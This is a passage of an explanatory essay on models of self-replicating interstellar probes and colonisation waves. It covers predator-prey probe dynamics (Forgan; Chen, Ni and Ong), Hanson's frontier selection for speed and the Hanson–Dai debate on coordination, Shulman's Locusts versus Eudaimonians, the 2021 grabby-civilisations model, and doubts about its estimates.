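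He placed 500 stars in a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the galaxy's centre and linked them into a network. Each star could support 20,000 prey, for a total of 10 million. He started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star and let both spread.

In Forgan's model, the populations of predator and prey probes rose and fell about every nine million years, then settled down. When he made travel between stars much rarer, they took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When he let the stars differ in how fast prey could breed or how many prey they could support, the numbers kept fluctuating. Many prey survived in every case, so he called predators a weak explanation for why nobody has seen any probes, "in effect not a solution at all".

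In the same model, predators would severely limit any one kind of probe. With Forgan's main settings and no travel, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Without predators there would be 20,000 prey per star, so predators remove 95% of them. The 500 stars would still have half a million prey between them, which is why predators fail to explain an empty sky. Doubling a star's resources would leave the number of prey at about 1,000 and slightly increase the number of predators.

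But the settings are only illustrative, and the result depends on predators that can eat nothing else. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unlikely, since a mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids. They modelled predators with that ability, assuming unlimited resources. In their main example, the predators made new probes from raw materials at 95% of the originals' rate and died off faster. The predators still drove the originals to extinction, because they could eat the originals and still had raw materials once the originals were gone. The predators then multiplied about as fast as the originals would have alone.

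Chen and colleagues expect each successful predator to give rise to new ones that replace it, so the original lineage disappears while the total number of probes keeps growing. If the probes carried uploads, a copy group could be wiped out by its own altered descendants, and the rest of the galaxy would still face a growing number of probes.

Chen and colleagues warn against programming a probe, as a precaution, to stop gathering resources once it can no longer recognise the original as its own kind. Linking those two abilities makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both, producing a predator that eats only the originals. This would hold down the total number of probes, which would hinder anyone exploring the galaxy but help anyone trying to limit the probes.

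Wiley doubted that predators could stop an expansion. The original probes fly outward as fast as they can, stopping only to reproduce. Predators fly no faster and have to make the same stops, so they never catch up with the leading probes and can only eat what those probes leave behind. In Forgan's model predators did follow the prey everywhere, but he started both at the same star.

### A race for empty stars

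Competition can change an expanding population even if its members don't prey on each other. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson asked what kind of colonist would be at the front of the expansion. His colonists launch "seeds", which land at stars or other useful places, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. An empty star belongs to whoever gets there first, because property rights are hard to enforce against a ship travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

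The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

resources ÷ (cost of a seed × launches needed for one survivor).

Faster seeds take more resources, and dust in space destroys more of them. The table shows the choice facing a colony with a million units of resources, using invented resource requirements for each seed.

| Type of seed | Cost of each | Seeds launched | Launches needed for one survivor | New colonies |
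|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Fast | 5,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Fastest sustainable | 20,000 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

Slow seeds would give a colony the most daughters, 100, but faster colonists take the stars at the front before those seeds arrive. Any lineage at the front that founds more than one colony on average could pull ahead by launching fewer, faster seeds. If it gives up too many seeds, it founds fewer than one colony on average and dies out. After enough generations, the only lineages left at the front are those that exactly replace themselves and put all their remaining resources into speed.

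Populations at the frontier put all their resources into speed and surviving the trip, much as people on subsistence wages spend everything on staying alive. Protecting the seeds they send out can be worth a great deal of those resources. If dust destroys seeds at a constant rate and only one plain seed in a trillion would survive the flight, making seeds twice as good at penetrating dust would raise survival to one in a million. Each better seed would then be worth a million plain ones.

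The paper predicts that colonists will use whatever lets them grow quickly and then launch their seeds, rather than burn everything as its title suggests. Few stay behind, and those who do are in a hurry to leave, so the frontier moves on and leaves "vast unused resources". On this view, the most aggressive colonists would stop far short of the physical limit at each star, because using the rest would take too long.

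### Could colonists agree to slow down?

Hanson's result holds only if colonists want different things and act independently. His *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) says that our descendants' behaviour in space would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial period. If they didn't coordinate, selection would determine their behaviour. A united copy group might seem well placed to agree on a slower expansion and keep more resources for its members to live on.

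The group would have trouble enforcing the agreement. Hanson and Dai discussed the problem by email in March 1998. In a message headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson argued that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the rest grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Those colonists are already travelling at the fastest speed they can sustain, so a pursuer has to use up resources faster than it can replace them. Dai suggested that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. The group would then depend on their loyalty, and a colony 100 light years from home has to wait 200 years for a reply.

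Dai also asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions. In that case, each region would put its resources into its border and might leave its interior almost untouched. Hanson replied that the interior probably wouldn't stay untouched for long, but that somebody would have to work out a model.

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they make short hops, while colonists who made long jumps would go through few. In the share equation, a type with a 1% advantage per generation needed 924 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. Crossing the galaxy in hops of ten light years takes 10,000 generations, which is more than enough. Crossing it in jumps of 10,000 light years takes ten, which would raise that type's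 share to only about 1.1%. If every seed carried an exact copy of the same file, selection would have no differences to act on, however many generations passed.

The advantage of pursuing only expansion may be small. In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill their stars with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as quickly as possible. He asked how much of the universe the Locusts would gain by giving up everything else.

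Extra energy adds very little speed to a ship already travelling close to the speed of light. A ship whose kinetic energy equals the energy in its own mass (E = mc²) travels at 87% of the speed of light. Ten times as much energy takes it to 99.6%, and 100 times as much to 99.995%. Once both sides can reach 99.6%, Locusts who use ten times as much energy as the Eudaimonians arrive only about 4,100 years earlier after a journey of a million light years. The Locusts would still win any empty galaxy that both sides were racing for, but the Eudaimonians would keep the stars they had already settled and have resources left to enjoy them.

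### Expansions that end at each other's borders

Hanson's 1998 model covers a single wave of colonists and leaves out what happens if it meets another. He and three co-authors addressed this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands fast, lasts a long time, visibly changes the space it controls, and prevents new civilisations from arising there. In their model, each grabby civilisation grows until it meets others.

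A head start matters much less between civilisations separated by vast distances than among uploads on Earth, where a year's lead could be overwhelming. Suppose two civilisations a billion light years apart both expand at almost the speed of light, but one starts 100 million years earlier, a lead hundreds of times as long as the human species has existed. The first covers 100 million light years before the second starts, and they split the remaining 900 million equally. They meet 550 million light years from the first one's home and 450 million from the second's.

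Hanson and his co-authors tried to explain why humans appeared so early. They assumed that advanced life must complete several very unlikely steps, such as the evolution of complex cells. The chance that a planet has completed n steps by time t rises in proportion to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet is 64 times as likely to have finished by the age of ten billion years as by five billion. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear on their planets long after today.

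Grabby civilisations would explain why humans are not among those latecomers. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisations can appear, so any civilisation that sees no others in its sky must have arisen before then.

The model has three parameters, and the paper estimates each to within about a factor of four. It uses the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, the date of humanity's appearance to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise, and the absence of visible ones to estimate how fast they expand. If a civilisation set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light, its light would reach Earth a billion years before its ships. At 90% of the speed of light, the gap would be only 110 million years. Slow expansions would therefore be visible from much of the space they hadn't yet reached, so the fact that humans see none suggests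 that grabby civilisations expand quickly.

The main estimates are that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Even the smallest of these territories would contain about 10¹⁶ stars, so a copy group that came to run such a civilisation would have an enormous number of members despite holding a tiny share of the universe.

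The paper is also relevant to Sagan and Newman's hope that most civilisations restrain themselves. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, quiet ones must be more common, but perhaps not common enough for our galaxy to contain any others. We can expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if the chance that a quiet civilisation turns grabby is about one in 10,000 or lower.

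### How far to trust the estimates

The model's argument depends on humans being early. If planets around small stars can't support life, there will be far fewer latecomers, and humans will look less unusual. Humans will also look less unusual if the supposedly unlikely steps were fairly easy but had to wait for suitable conditions, such as enough oxygen in the air. The model also assumes that humanity appeared at a typical time for a grabby civilisation to arise, which is a lot to infer from a single example that isn't yet grabby.

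*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread between stars without building anything visible from a distance, so an empty sky would be weak evidence that nobody was expanding. The paper accepts that the grabby model limits how many expanding civilisations there can be. It recommends looking for small artefacts nearby as well as for galaxy-sized engineering. Ellery reports that a spacecraft has mapped the Moon in enough detail to show objects half a metre across and found no artefacts, but that nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly enough to rule out a probe.

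Hanson's earlier paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, supports the same objection. It describes colonists who hurry on and leave behind regions that look empty, and he suggested that a wave of them might already have passed the solar system. The grabby civilisations in the 2021 paper, by contrast, stay and change what they occupy. If the earlier paper is right, we can infer little from the empty sky about how fast anyone is expanding.

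The grabby model also does not explain why the borders would hold. Two civilisations that met might fight, trade or merge. An attacker would have some disadvantages, since colonists who had used all their resources for speed would have little left to fight with, and help from the old settlements behind them could take millions of years to arrive. But the defenders at the border would have been racing too, and would be just as short of resources.
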